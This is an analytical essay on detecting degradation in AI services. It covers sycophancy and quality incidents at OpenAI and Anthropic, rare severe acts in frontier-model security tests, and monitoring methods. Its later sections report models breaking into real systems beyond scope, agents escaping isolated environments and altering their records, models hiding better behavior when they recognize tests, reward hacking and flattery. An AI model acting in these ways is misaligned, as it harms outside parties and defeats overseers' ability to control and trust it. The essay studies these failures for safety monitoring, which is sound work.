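None of these studies shows that a substitute for labels gave advance warning of an abrupt failure in live use. Białek et al. used census data from past years. Garg et al., Baek et al. and Li et al. compared fixed datasets, which have no failure date from which to measure lead time. In *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, Tan, Shih and Yang (2025) of American Express used numerical simulations to test their drift detector for cases where labels are late.

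The hospital test by Nguyen and colleagues comes closest. They trained a model on patients from before 2018 and ran D3M on the records of later patients, half a year at a time. The model's performance hardly fell, and D3M raised few false alarms. To test D3M on a harmful change, they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and mixed other age groups into the test data. D3M detected the change, but the researchers had created it themselves, so the result doesn't show how early D3M would warn of a real failure.

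A perfect substitute for labels would remove the 60-day wait. It would probably also remove much of the 25-day detection delay, because it could use every prediction. A decline that began two weeks before a failure might then be detected in time.

An operator with late labels is well placed to run the missing test. The operator would record the substitute's estimate and any alarms each day, then compare them with that day's true accuracy when the labels arrive 60 days later.

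## What went wrong in language-model services

Most answers from a language model are never labeled right or wrong, so the companies that run these models rely on other signals. They use evaluations, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers or grading rules, and A/B tests, in which they give a new version to a small group of users and compare their behavior with everyone else's. They also read complaints. OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of three incidents in 2025 and 2026, with enough dates to tell which of these signals came first.

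### A flattering update at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a spring 2025 update that made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. This update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the reward that had been limiting flattery.

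Before the launch, evaluations generally looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its launch process, and it released the version.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. OpenAI watched early use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

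From those dates alone, the failure appears abrupt, with no decline before it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders received an influx of puzzling emails in March. The emails came from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman forwarded them to colleagues and asked them to look into the matter three and a half to eight weeks before the April update reached everyone.

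The version that OpenAI restored in April dated from late March and was also sycophantic. After users complained about the April update, Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. A smaller failure therefore seems to have preceded the larger one, though it came with its own release rather than developing gradually. It is unclear whether the emails started before or after that release.

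The metrics that OpenAI followed would not have shown a decline in either month. Users preferred the April version's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily, so those measures went up. A rule like JD.com's, which requires a 5% drop, would not have been triggered. The March emails expressed delight rather than complaints.

The rollback also restored less than it seemed to. OpenAI kept the March version because it had improved in mathematics, science and coding, and did not replace GPT-4o as the default until August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and describe harmful conversations that continued through the spring and summer, even though the service was back to normal by the end of April when measured against the March version. Simulated medical software got worse in the same way when each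 update only had to be nearly as good as the one before.

### Why OpenAI overruled its testers

The two accounts agree that OpenAI overruled a warning but differ on how clearly the warning identified the problem. OpenAI writes that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the update too eager to validate users, and three employees told them that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy.

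The testers' unease deserved more weight than it got, even if it was vague. The A/B test measured whether people liked the new version, and people tend to like flattery, so either a sycophantic update or a better one could have won. As an invented example, if one update in ten is too flattering and both kinds are equally likely to win an A/B test, a win leaves the probability of a problem at 10%. If testers feel uneasy about 60% of flattering updates and 15% of sound ones, their unease raises that probability to 31%. More A/B data would not cancel the testers' evidence if the test could not tell the two kinds of update apart.

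A 31% risk would justify a week's delay if a bad launch would do more than about three times as much harm as the delay. Such a launch could affect many people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after the rollback, says 500 million people use ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI has since promised to let qualitative judgments block a launch even when the A/B results look good. That should catch more failures like this one, but it will also delay some sound updates. OpenAI has published no record of how often its testers' unease is justified. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. Anthropic had developed one in 2022, so OpenAI could have avoided this gap.

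### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces poor answers from its Claude models in the summer of 2025 to a routing error, a faulty server setting and a compiler bug. A small fault was present for more than three weeks before a large one, which is closer to the pattern operators hope for.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 5 | The routing error begins and affects about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4, one of the Claude models |
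| August 25 | A faulty setting on some servers starts to corrupt answers |
| August 26 | New code for choosing words exposes the compiler bug |
| August 29 | A routine load-balancing change worsens the routing error, and complaints jump |
| August 31 | In the worst hour, the routing error affects 16% of Sonnet 4 requests |
| September 2 | Anthropic rolls back the faulty setting |
| September 4 | Anthropic fixes the routing and begins to roll back the new code, starting with the model Haiku 3.5 |
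| September 12 | Anthropic rolls back the new code for Opus 3 |
| September 18 | The routing fix reaches the last outside platform |

The routing error sent ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. Its early effect appeared all at once and stayed small, so it doesn't meet the definition of gradual degradation, but it was a precursor. The load-balancing change on August 29 caused harm by sending more requests to the same wrong servers, and it should have been harmless if Anthropic had fixed the routing by then. The error began 24 days before that change, and Anthropic fixed the routing six days after complaints jumped.

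The fault would have been hard to detect in time by evaluating answer quality. Suppose that 90% of answers are normally good and that every misrouted answer is bad. Misrouting 0.8% of requests then lowers the share of good answers to 89.3%. With one false alarm per 100,000 graded answers, the CUSUM formula gives a detection delay of about 41,000 graded answers, compared with about 134 when 16% of requests are misrouted. A team that graded 1,000 answers a day would have needed about 41 days, or longer if some misrouted answers were fine, as many probably were. Counting the ordinary requests that arrived at the long-text servers requires no grading and could have exposed the error on its first day.

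The errors were also spread unevenly across users, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages from the same user were likely to go there too. If 1,000 users each sent 100 requests and 0.8% of all requests were misrouted at random, about 55% of users would have at least one request misrouted, and hardly any would have more than a few. If the errors all fell on the same users, eight people would have every request misrouted and the other 992 would be unaffected. The real pattern was between these extremes. About 30% of the people who used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, during the period had at least one message misrouted.

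Anthropic admits that its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, if a stray Thai character breaks a program, the model may use the error message to correct the line and then pass the test, even though a user would have seen the mistake. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong.

Anthropic had trouble telling the first reports, in early August, from normal variation in feedback. It noticed the jump in reports on August 29 but did not immediately connect it with a routine change made the same day. Different models were failing in different ways, and some users saw no problem. Anthropic's public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), lists two faults as resolved in an entry dated September 9. An entry three days later adds that one of them had also affected Opus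 3.

The compiler bug had no early phase to detect. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing among the most probable next tokens, which are words or parts of words. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate method to find these tokens, but under certain conditions it returned completely wrong results. A workaround engineers had added in December 2024 for another problem happened to hide this fault. They removed the workaround on August 26, believing they had fixed the other problem's underlying cause. Like Cloudflare's limit of 200 features, the fault had affected nobody until that day.

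InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the engineer Mike Hearn, who was struck that there seemed to be no unit tests, which check one small part of a program at a time, and objected that Anthropic's remedy was mainly to run more evaluations. This is a good point about the compiler bug, because comparing the approximate method with an exact one is much more direct than waiting for answers to get worse. Such a test might still have missed a bug that appeared or disappeared depending on how many requests were processed together. Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability during the incident, had written in 2021 that many incidents are first detected in public.

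### Three changes that looked like one decline

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code again complained that it was getting worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the problems to three changes to the product. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the models' parameters had not changed.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium after some users had waited so long that the program seemed frozen. On March 26, it released a change meant to save money and time when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. The program was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, but a bug made it do so at every later turn. On April 16, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words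 between actions and usually 100 words in a final answer.

The table shows which changes were in effect at each stage. The figures in the last column are invented. They are based on the assumption that Claude Code normally completes 80% of its tasks, and that lower effort reduces this rate by one percentage point, the deletion bug by two, and the prompt line by three.

| Period in 2026 | Changes in effect | Tasks completed (invented) |
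|---|---|---|
| March 4–25 | Lower effort | 79% |
| March 26–April 6 | Lower effort, deletion bug | 77% |
| April 7–9 | Deletion bug | 78% |
| April 10–15 | None | 80% |
| April 16–19 | Prompt line | 77% |

Weekly averages available on April 7 would have been 80% before the first change, 79% for the next three weeks, then 77.3% and 77.1%. These figures reflect two drops with separate causes, though they look like slow decay. The lower effort setting did not cause the deletion bug, which would have arrived on March 26 even if Anthropic had reversed the setting in mid-March. The only link between the changes is that all three were meant to save time or computation. They were not a gradual decline that led to a failure, though a series of such changes might be a reason to test the next one more thoroughly.

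The deletion bug did cause gradual degradation within a single session. The model kept working while losing more and more of the reasoning behind its earlier decisions, and users saw it grow forgetful and repetitive. Across the service as a whole, the change was abrupt and came on the day of release. Anthropic thinks the bug also made users reach their usage limits sooner, because each deletion forced its servers to reprocess text that would otherwise have stayed in a cache, a store of recently processed text. The rate of failed cache lookups can be measured without labels, so it might have served as a proxy signal.

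The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Staff didn't run into it because many of them used a different version of Claude Code from the public, and two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

The lower effort setting is a different case because Anthropic had tested its effects beforehand. The tests showed slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits, and the company accepted the tradeoff. Within days, users reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic spent a month trying to address this by making the setting more visible, but most users left it at medium, and the company restored the old default on April 7.

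### How small a drop can an evaluation detect?

Anthropic tested the prompt line internally for several weeks before releasing it and found no loss on its chosen evaluations. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One showed a 3% drop for both models they tested, and they removed the line immediately.

MarginLab, an outside project, tests Claude Code every day on 50 programming tasks. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* reports that a change must be about 13.8 points to be statistically significant with 50 results, 4.8 points with 350 and 2.3 points with 1,400. Detecting a three-point drop would therefore take roughly 800 to 1,100 results, or more than two weeks of daily tests. The prompt line was in use for four days, long enough for only 200 results. But a company can run as many tests as it can pay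 for before a release, so Anthropic's difficulty probably had more to do with which tasks it chose than with how many.

The tracker had already raised one alarm that was hard to interpret. In January 2026, qwesr123 reported a statistically significant drop of about 4% over the past month in *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking*, a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News. Thariq, of the Claude Code team, replied that Anthropic had introduced a fault on January 26 and rolled it back on January 28. That fault can hardly explain the whole drop, because it was present on only three days out of 30 and would have had to lower the score by 40 points on those days to bring the month's average down by four. A co-author of the benchmark family that the tracker uses thought much of the movement could be noise, and advised running 300 tasks five or ten times a day.

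### How much complaints are worth

User complaints were Anthropic's first signal of problems in 2025 and again in 2026. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, concluded from the second postmortem that two months of complaints had reflected real problems. Complaints have clear advantages over evaluations because they come from real work, arrive within hours and can describe a failure that nobody had written a test for.

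In 2023, researchers at Stanford and Berkeley reported that ChatGPT's behavior had changed considerably between March and June of that year, and users have suspected hidden decline ever since. *Need to have serious discussion with the $200/month plan*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes a "honeymoon phase" after each new release, followed by slow degradation. That may be true, but users would also report this if the model stayed the same while they gave it harder work and got used to its strengths.

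Suppose a service has 100,000 conversations a day, and one user in 1,000 complains after a good conversation and one in 20 after a bad one. On a normal day it gets about 100 complaints. A fault in 0.8% of conversations raises this to about 139, and a fault in 16% raises it to about 884. If counts often swing by 50 because of an outage or a popular post, nobody will notice the small fault, but the large one will be obvious. Anthropic had a similar experience in August 2025.

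User complaints show that something is wrong more reliably than they show what is wrong. In early April 2026, a user published an analysis of session logs and argued that Claude's thinking had become about 67% shallower by late February. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny on Hacker News, replied that a new display setting kept the thinking out of the stored logs, which had probably distorted the analysis. Cherny defended the medium effort default as the best balance for most users. Another user answered that quality had fallen even on high effort, so the default could not fully explain the decline. Cherny asked for examples to see whether this was a fault or "within variance".

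According to one comment, the discussion took place on April 6. Anthropic restored high effort the next day, and on April 10 it fixed the deletion bug, which had been active throughout the discussion. The log analysis may have been wrong about the cause, and the second user may not have been describing that bug. But both were right that the product had become worse, and the second user was right that the effort setting could not fully explain the decline.

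Answering such reports slowly can drive users away, and users who leave stop sending reports. Fortune (2026) found users who felt "gaslit" by the company's response, and several said they had cancelled their subscriptions.

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its programming tool, Codex, in October 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that neither the team's own use nor its main product metrics showed a problem, but that the team still assigned some of its best engineers to look for one. They found no single large fault. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that could make Codex switch languages mid-answer had affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

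They also found a decline that was probably gradual. When a session gets too long, Codex writes a summary of it and continues from that summary. Each summary makes its work less accurate, and a growing share of sessions was using this feature. If Codex completed 80% of tasks without a summary and 70% with one, and the share of sessions with a summary rose from 10% to 30%, overall success would fall from 79% to 77%. This would happen without anything in the software breaking, and it need not lead to an abrupt failure.

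Engineers found real faults in all three investigations that began with complaints, but these cases may overstate how reliably complaints indicate a fault. Companies have less reason to publish an investigation that finds nothing, and a search as thorough as OpenAI's would probably turn up small faults in any large service. OpenAI's Codex team reviewed more than 100 code changes and removed over 60 optional settings. One of the oddities they found, two extra line breaks in each request, turned out to be harmless.

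OpenAI's search missed another Codex fault, which Fitch, a developer outside the company, traces to a release of October 1, 2025. Programs that Codex started could run with different settings from the user's own, without an error message. Fitch reported the fault on January 8, 2026, more than two months after OpenAI had published its findings.

Complaints can also result from overload, one of the few causes of failure for which theory predicts an early sign. *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"* describes garbled and repetitive output from the Chinese company's GLM-5 models, which handle hundreds of millions of calls a day from coding agents.

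### A habit that grew over several versions

The clearest case of a trait that built up over time is trivial. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that its models mentioned goblins more and more often. Use of the word in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. A safety researcher had noticed the habit and asked colleagues to measure it, but the numbers did not look especially alarming and OpenAI didn't find the cause at the time. The habit grew stronger with GPT-5.4, and the company investigated again.

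This time engineers broke the figures down by personality, a setting that lets users choose ChatGPT's style. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times that of all other responses. A reward signal meant to encourage a playful style had been favoring replies that mentioned creatures. The habit then spread to other styles, partly because OpenAI further trained the models on some of their own replies.

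No abrupt failure followed the rise in November, so it counts as a false alarm in measuring precision, and leaving it alone for a few months did little harm. Yet the mechanism was close to the one behind the flattering update, in which a reward favored something that people liked in small amounts. It would have been hard to tell which of the two was under way from a modest rise in one kind of phrase.

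OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and removed the reward. The next model, GPT-5.5, had the habit too because it had started training before the company found the cause.

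## What slow decline can and cannot reveal about frontier models

The goblin habit grew slowly, showed up in a simple word count and did little harm. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, worry more about single acts that do serious damage, such as an agent breaking into a company's computers. An average can track a loss of quality because the loss affects a noticeable share of answers, but a rare severe act hardly changes it. If a model carries out a million runs a day, where a run is one complete task or conversation, and does something dangerous in ten of them, the share of safe runs falls by a thousandth of a percentage point.

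Severe acts can also become more common while quality improves, because a model that gets better at its work may get better at causing damage too.

### What clean tests can rule out

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests and sees no severe act. If the real rate is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)^10,000, which drops to 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000. The tests therefore rule out rates above that with 95% confidence. At a million runs a day, the model could still commit up to 300 severe acts a day. Lowering that limit to one a day would take about three million clean tests.

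A trend in such a low rate is even harder to detect. Suppose the rate doubles with each new version, from 1 in 100,000 to 8 in 100,000 over four versions, and the developer runs 10,000 tests on each. The chance of seeing no severe acts in any of the tests is 22%, and the most likely total is one, which is too few to show a trend. Yet at a million runs a day, severe acts would have increased from 10 a day to 80.

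In July 2026 Anthropic reported real events of about this rarity. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which a model gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems, or about one per 47,000 runs. At that rate, a sample of 10,000 runs would have about an 81% chance of containing no incidents.

This average covers circumstances with very different rates. Anthropic later simulated a security exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope, and its model Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. An automated auditor was trying to provoke such behavior, so the figure is probably too high. But even if the true rate there were 20%, ten runs would have an 89% chance of producing at least one such action. The acts were rare largely because the circumstances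 were rare, and 10,000 clean tests provide no evidence about circumstances they did not include.

### Forecasting rare behavior from small tests

A test that records only pass or fail doesn't show how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, recover some of this information by estimating each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behavior. A query with an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 will almost always pass a single test. To estimate the probability, they can sample many answers to the same query and count the bad ones, or calculate the probability that the model assigns to one particular harmful answer, which takes much less compute.

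Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. It is roughly the highest value a developer should expect among n queries. Jones and colleagues found that for large n it approximately follows

−ln Q(n) = K · n^(−c),

where K and c are constants. They fit the constants to the ten highest probabilities in a small test set and extend the curve to larger n.

For example, suppose the worst one in 100 test queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst one in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and under the formula it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in queries. The worst of 10,000 queries should then have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60. The developer can make this forecast even if no answer in the test was harmful.

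Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% did. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model, and forecasting too low is more dangerous than forecasting too high. With accuracy to within a factor of ten, a developer can distinguish a behavior expected in the first week from one expected in the first decade, but can't detect that a rate has doubled.

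The forecasts also assume that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as the test queries and that the curve keeps its shape. Jones and colleagues checked the shape over at most three orders of magnitude, whereas forecasting from 10,000 tests to a billion queries would span five. The security exercises broke the first assumption, because Anthropic had never tested a model on an exercise with no permitted solution and mixed evidence about whether the model's surroundings were real.

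The method follows one unchanged model as the number of queries grows, so it cannot predict how the next version will behave. Within a single version, though, it comes closest to giving gradual warning of a rare act. Jones and colleagues propose, but did not test, tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment. That probability could rise before the first harmful answer appears, just as the average fraud score could fall for months before any fraud got through.

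### Failures late in long tasks

Long tasks give a decline more time to develop. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), language-model agents ran a simulated vending machine business. Each job was simple on its own, but the agents' performance often deteriorated over long periods. This agrees with the earlier finding that agents' accuracy per step falls toward the end of long runs.

The final result of a run is a poor guide to slow decline. An agent that trades well for ten months and then stops restocking may end the year with the same balance as one that was mediocre throughout. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test in which agents run vending machines at several sites, argues that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail, so it also examines how performance changes over time. An operator can track a live agent's performance in the same way and stop it partway.

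Severe acts can also build up within a single run. In July 2026, during a security test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos 5 attacked real people who had nothing to do with the test. AISI (2026) reports that the attack did no real-world harm. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the recorded run in simulation and asked the model about its target. The further the task had gone, the more often the model said the target was simulated, although the evidence did not support this.

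They also put eight models through 100 simulated security exercises. The models typically moved through five stages, from looking into an outside target to trying to complete an attack on it. An alarm at the first stage would catch most attempted attacks, because they rarely happen without earlier steps. The proportion of false alarms would vary widely, though. All eight models often looked into outside targets, but the share of runs that reached the last stage ranged from zero to 60%.

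Low precision matters less here than for a fraud model, since responding to an alarm may only mean pausing one run while someone reads it. It is less certain that the alarm would come early enough. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours, but a monitor has only the time between the first stage and the last to give a warning, and that may be much shorter.

### Did an earlier measurement signal the 2026 incidents?

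Anthropic eventually counted four incidents, all in security exercises from the same outside partner. A configuration error had given the models internet access they weren't supposed to have, whereas AISI had given its models access deliberately. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope in nine of AISI's 43 runs, with its usual safeguards against hacking turned off.

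No declining metric revealed either problem. AISI's *Incident Report* states that its security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28. In a September 2026 assessment of its own four incidents, Anthropic writes that its pre-release checks "did not warn us" that misbehavior this severe was present.

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One practiced on tasks that could not be completed and was rewarded for accepting this. The other was not trained on these tasks and did slightly worse on tests of whether it behaved as intended. The difference was within the normal variation between training runs, so Anthropic could not have known from these tests that it was real. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now calls leaving out those tasks a mistake that probably made the model worse behaved.

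Anthropic had also described milder forms of the same behavior in system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. In a business simulation, for instance, Claude Fable 5 justified price-fixing after calling it unethical. Such reports showed what could go wrong, but not that a severe case was near.

Anthropic traces the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue its task. Anthropic had not been tracking this closely. When it later scored 11 models on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, the seven oldest averaged between about 4.5 and 5.9, and Mythos 5 averaged about 4, so someone watching the long-term trend would have seen improvement. Mythos 5 looked like a step backward only in comparison with Mythos Preview, which scored 2.4.

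Researchers have since run several new tests on older models, which shows what a trend-watcher might have seen.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely harmful action in a security exercise (Anthropic) | 21% | 22% | 39% | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Attempt to leave an isolated environment (Anthropic) | 56% | 48% | 35% | 59% | 15% | 0% |
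| Last stage of an attack on an outsider (Järviniemi and colleagues) | Not tested | Not tested | 8% | 60% | 1% | 0.3% |

On the first test, Opus 4.8 was clearly worse than Opus 4.7, and a careful team might have taken this as a warning about the next model. On the second, results improved steadily through Opus 4.8, then worsened with Mythos 5. A team would have had to choose the right test in advance, but neither test existed at the time.

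The reasons models gave for stopping may have been more informative than the rates. When Opus 4.8 did not complete an attack in AISI's exercises, it mostly cited practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5 mostly reasoned that attacking was harmful or out of scope. Opus 4.8's rate of 8% is therefore weak evidence of restraint, and a more capable model with the same inclinations might score higher.

A model could get an excellent score on a questionnaire about harm and still carry out a harmful attack. Järviniemi and colleagues edited the notes that Mythos 5 was working from to make it increasingly clear that its target was a real person. With enough edits, the model usually answered, when asked, that an attack would do harm, but it continued the attack in every sample they observed. It stopped in most samples only when they added an explicit instruction not to attack.

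Another possible warning came from AISI itself. On July 22, six days before AISI discovered the incident, Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five frontier models AISI had tested had cheated on security tasks. This was a good reason to supervise all such tests more closely, but it gave no reason to single out Mythos 5. AISI later told Cyber Daily that it had not anticipated the extent or severity of what happened.

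The clearest warning was an earlier incident that appeared as a single event in a log and would not have shown up in any average. In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into real systems during one of the partner's exercises, and nobody at Anthropic noticed until August. If someone had read that record in January, the company might have found the open internet connection months before Mythos 5 used one.

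### Short records

Frontier models also change too often for anyone to collect long records on one version. AISI was testing Mythos 5 in July 2026, Anthropic's September assessment already included Mythos 5.1, and by December 3 the company was describing Mythos 5.2. If a version is in service for six weeks, weekly measurement gives six points, while analysts recommend 30 to 50 for a single window when looking for critical slowing down. If labels take 60 days, the first one arrives after the version has been withdrawn, and the 90-day requirement worked out earlier is more than twice the version's lifetime. More traffic makes each point more precise but doesn't make the record longer.

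Combining several versions in one chart gives a longer series, but the changes between versions come mainly from training decisions. A straight line through the first three figures in the table's top row predicts about 45% for the next model. Mythos 5 scored 82%, and Opus 5 then scored 31%. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the possibility that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its risk assessment.

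The tests change as well. Opus 5 scored 31% on Anthropic's security exercise and 1% on AISI's, largely because the two tests count different things. A developer that replaced one with the other would see a false improvement. The developer can avoid this by running the new test on old versions of the model, if they still exist. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes the evaluation group METR, which could not query the main model behind a July 2026 incident at OpenAI. OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either.

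### Models that recognize tests

A steady test score can also hide a change if models behave better when they recognize a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of runs and never recognizes a test. The next version misbehaves in 20% of real runs but recognizes half of its tests and behaves well in those. A third version misbehaves in 40% of real runs and recognizes three-quarters of its tests. All three versions misbehave in 10% of tests, although the real rate has quadrupled.

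Something like this may have happened with the latest Claude models. In 2% of its runs in AISI's exercises, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its behavior was being tested. Later Claude models raised it much more often and attacked far less. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell how much of the fall in attacks, from 60% to 0.3%, reflects better behavior rather than better recognition of tests.

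Counting the runs in which a model mentions being tested gives only a lower bound on how often it recognizes a test. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translated the internal activity of Opus 4.6 into text and found cases in which the model appeared to recognize that it was being tested without saying so. A developer that removed only the runs with an explicit mention would therefore still include some in which the model had recognized the test.

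Tests can also overstate how often a model would misbehave in real use. In AISI's exercises, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. It attempted to complete an attack in 32% of runs, and might have done so less often on a network it believed was real. A chart of test scores over several versions therefore mixes changes in behavior with changes in how often the model recognizes a test, and the scores alone aren't enough to separate the two.

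### What other measures would have caught

Because many failures don't show up in trends, developers also rely on measures that work without a prior decline. The table compares what each measure would probably have done about the language-model service faults described earlier and the 2026 security-test incidents.

| Measure | Quality faults in 2025 and 2026 | Acts against real systems in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
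| Tests at every change | Flattery and the harmful prompt line, given suitable tests | Mythos 5's behavior, if the tests had included an exercise with no permitted solution |
| Staged rollout | Large faults, but not flattery, which users liked | Nothing, because the acts happened during testing |
| Fast rollback | Shorter incidents, no warning | No protection against the first act |
| Continuous tests on live traffic | Many faults within hours or days, if the checks measured the right thing | Most of the incidents, according to later replays |
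| Counts of near misses | The small routing error, weeks before the large one | The January incident, months before Mythos 5's |
| Monitors of internal activity | Unknown | Weak evidence about Mythos 5 |

Testing at every change suits frontier models because most of their sudden failures begin with a change. Anthropic now runs its simulated security exercise before each release, and the exercise would have flagged Mythos 5. But Anthropic designed the exercise around that failure, so catching it is an easy success, and the company expects that other gaps remain. The environment a model runs in also needs testing. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended, which someone could have checked without running a model.

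Sample size limits what a staged rollout can show, just as it limits testing. If 1% of a million daily runs go to a new version, one clean day provides 10,000 runs, which is still consistent with up to 300 severe acts a day at full scale. A clean month lowers that limit to about ten a day, but by then a version that is in use for only six weeks will soon be replaced. Rollback can follow within minutes and needs no forecast, so it is valuable when answers get worse, but it cannot undo a break-in that has already happened.

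Continuous tests on live traffic have the best evidence so far. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation right after it responds. The method flagged 94% of the high-priority cases that a stronger classifier had identified and 1% of harmless conversations, and since June it has exposed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. If 100 of a million daily conversations were high-priority, it would catch 94 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so reviewers would depend on the priority score attached to each alarm. The method also mainly targets misuse by people, which is a different problem from a model that exceeds its instructions.

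Anthropic replayed three of its incidents through monitors of the models' actions. Monitors it built afterward to block escapes from isolated environments reliably caught the behavior. The filter in its programming tool would have stopped two of the three incidents. A monitor that read the models' written reasoning would probably have missed Mythos 5, flagging only about 1% of its actions, because the reasoning described everything as simulated. Without that reasoning, the same monitor flagged about 50%, so developers should probably run it both with and without the reasoning.

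In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left their isolated test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI estimates, in a passage Henry quotes, that its current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted its security team "more than a day before" the break-in. That would have been enough time to stop the test, but the monitor wasn't running. The estimate is the company's own and comes from a case it already understood. METR found that the agents had altered small parts of about 7% of the records it evaluated, so the written reasoning a monitor reads is not necessarily accurate.

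Counting near misses makes rare events easier to study. If near misses are 100 times as common as incidents, and incidents occur once in 47,000 runs, 10,000 runs should contain only 0.2 incidents but about 21 near misses, enough to make a doubling visible. The count is a reliable guide to incidents only while the ratio stays roughly constant, and in AISI's exercises that ratio varied greatly between models. Examining each near miss may therefore be more useful than plotting the total. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists an October 2026 report on unintended actions during tests and internal use, so other developers can learn from some of these cases.

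Monitors of internal activity could help when a model's written reasoning is incomplete or misleading. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes detectors that pick up a clear internal signal when a model cheats to earn a reward in training. For the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic's readings of the model's internal activity gave only weak evidence that the model's statements were more confident than its internal state. Anthropic's interpretability team has prioritized such monitors because it is concerned that written reasoning will reveal less as models improve (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026).

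### Why developers should still plot trends

Quality still declines slowly in some cases. For example, the share of Codex sessions that relied on summaries grew over time. Tests run only when the software changes would have missed this, because the software had not changed. Averages are also easy to compute from data developers already have.

Testing each change can also miss a series of small losses, as happened in the simulations of medical software. A chart that compares every version with one fixed baseline shows these losses.

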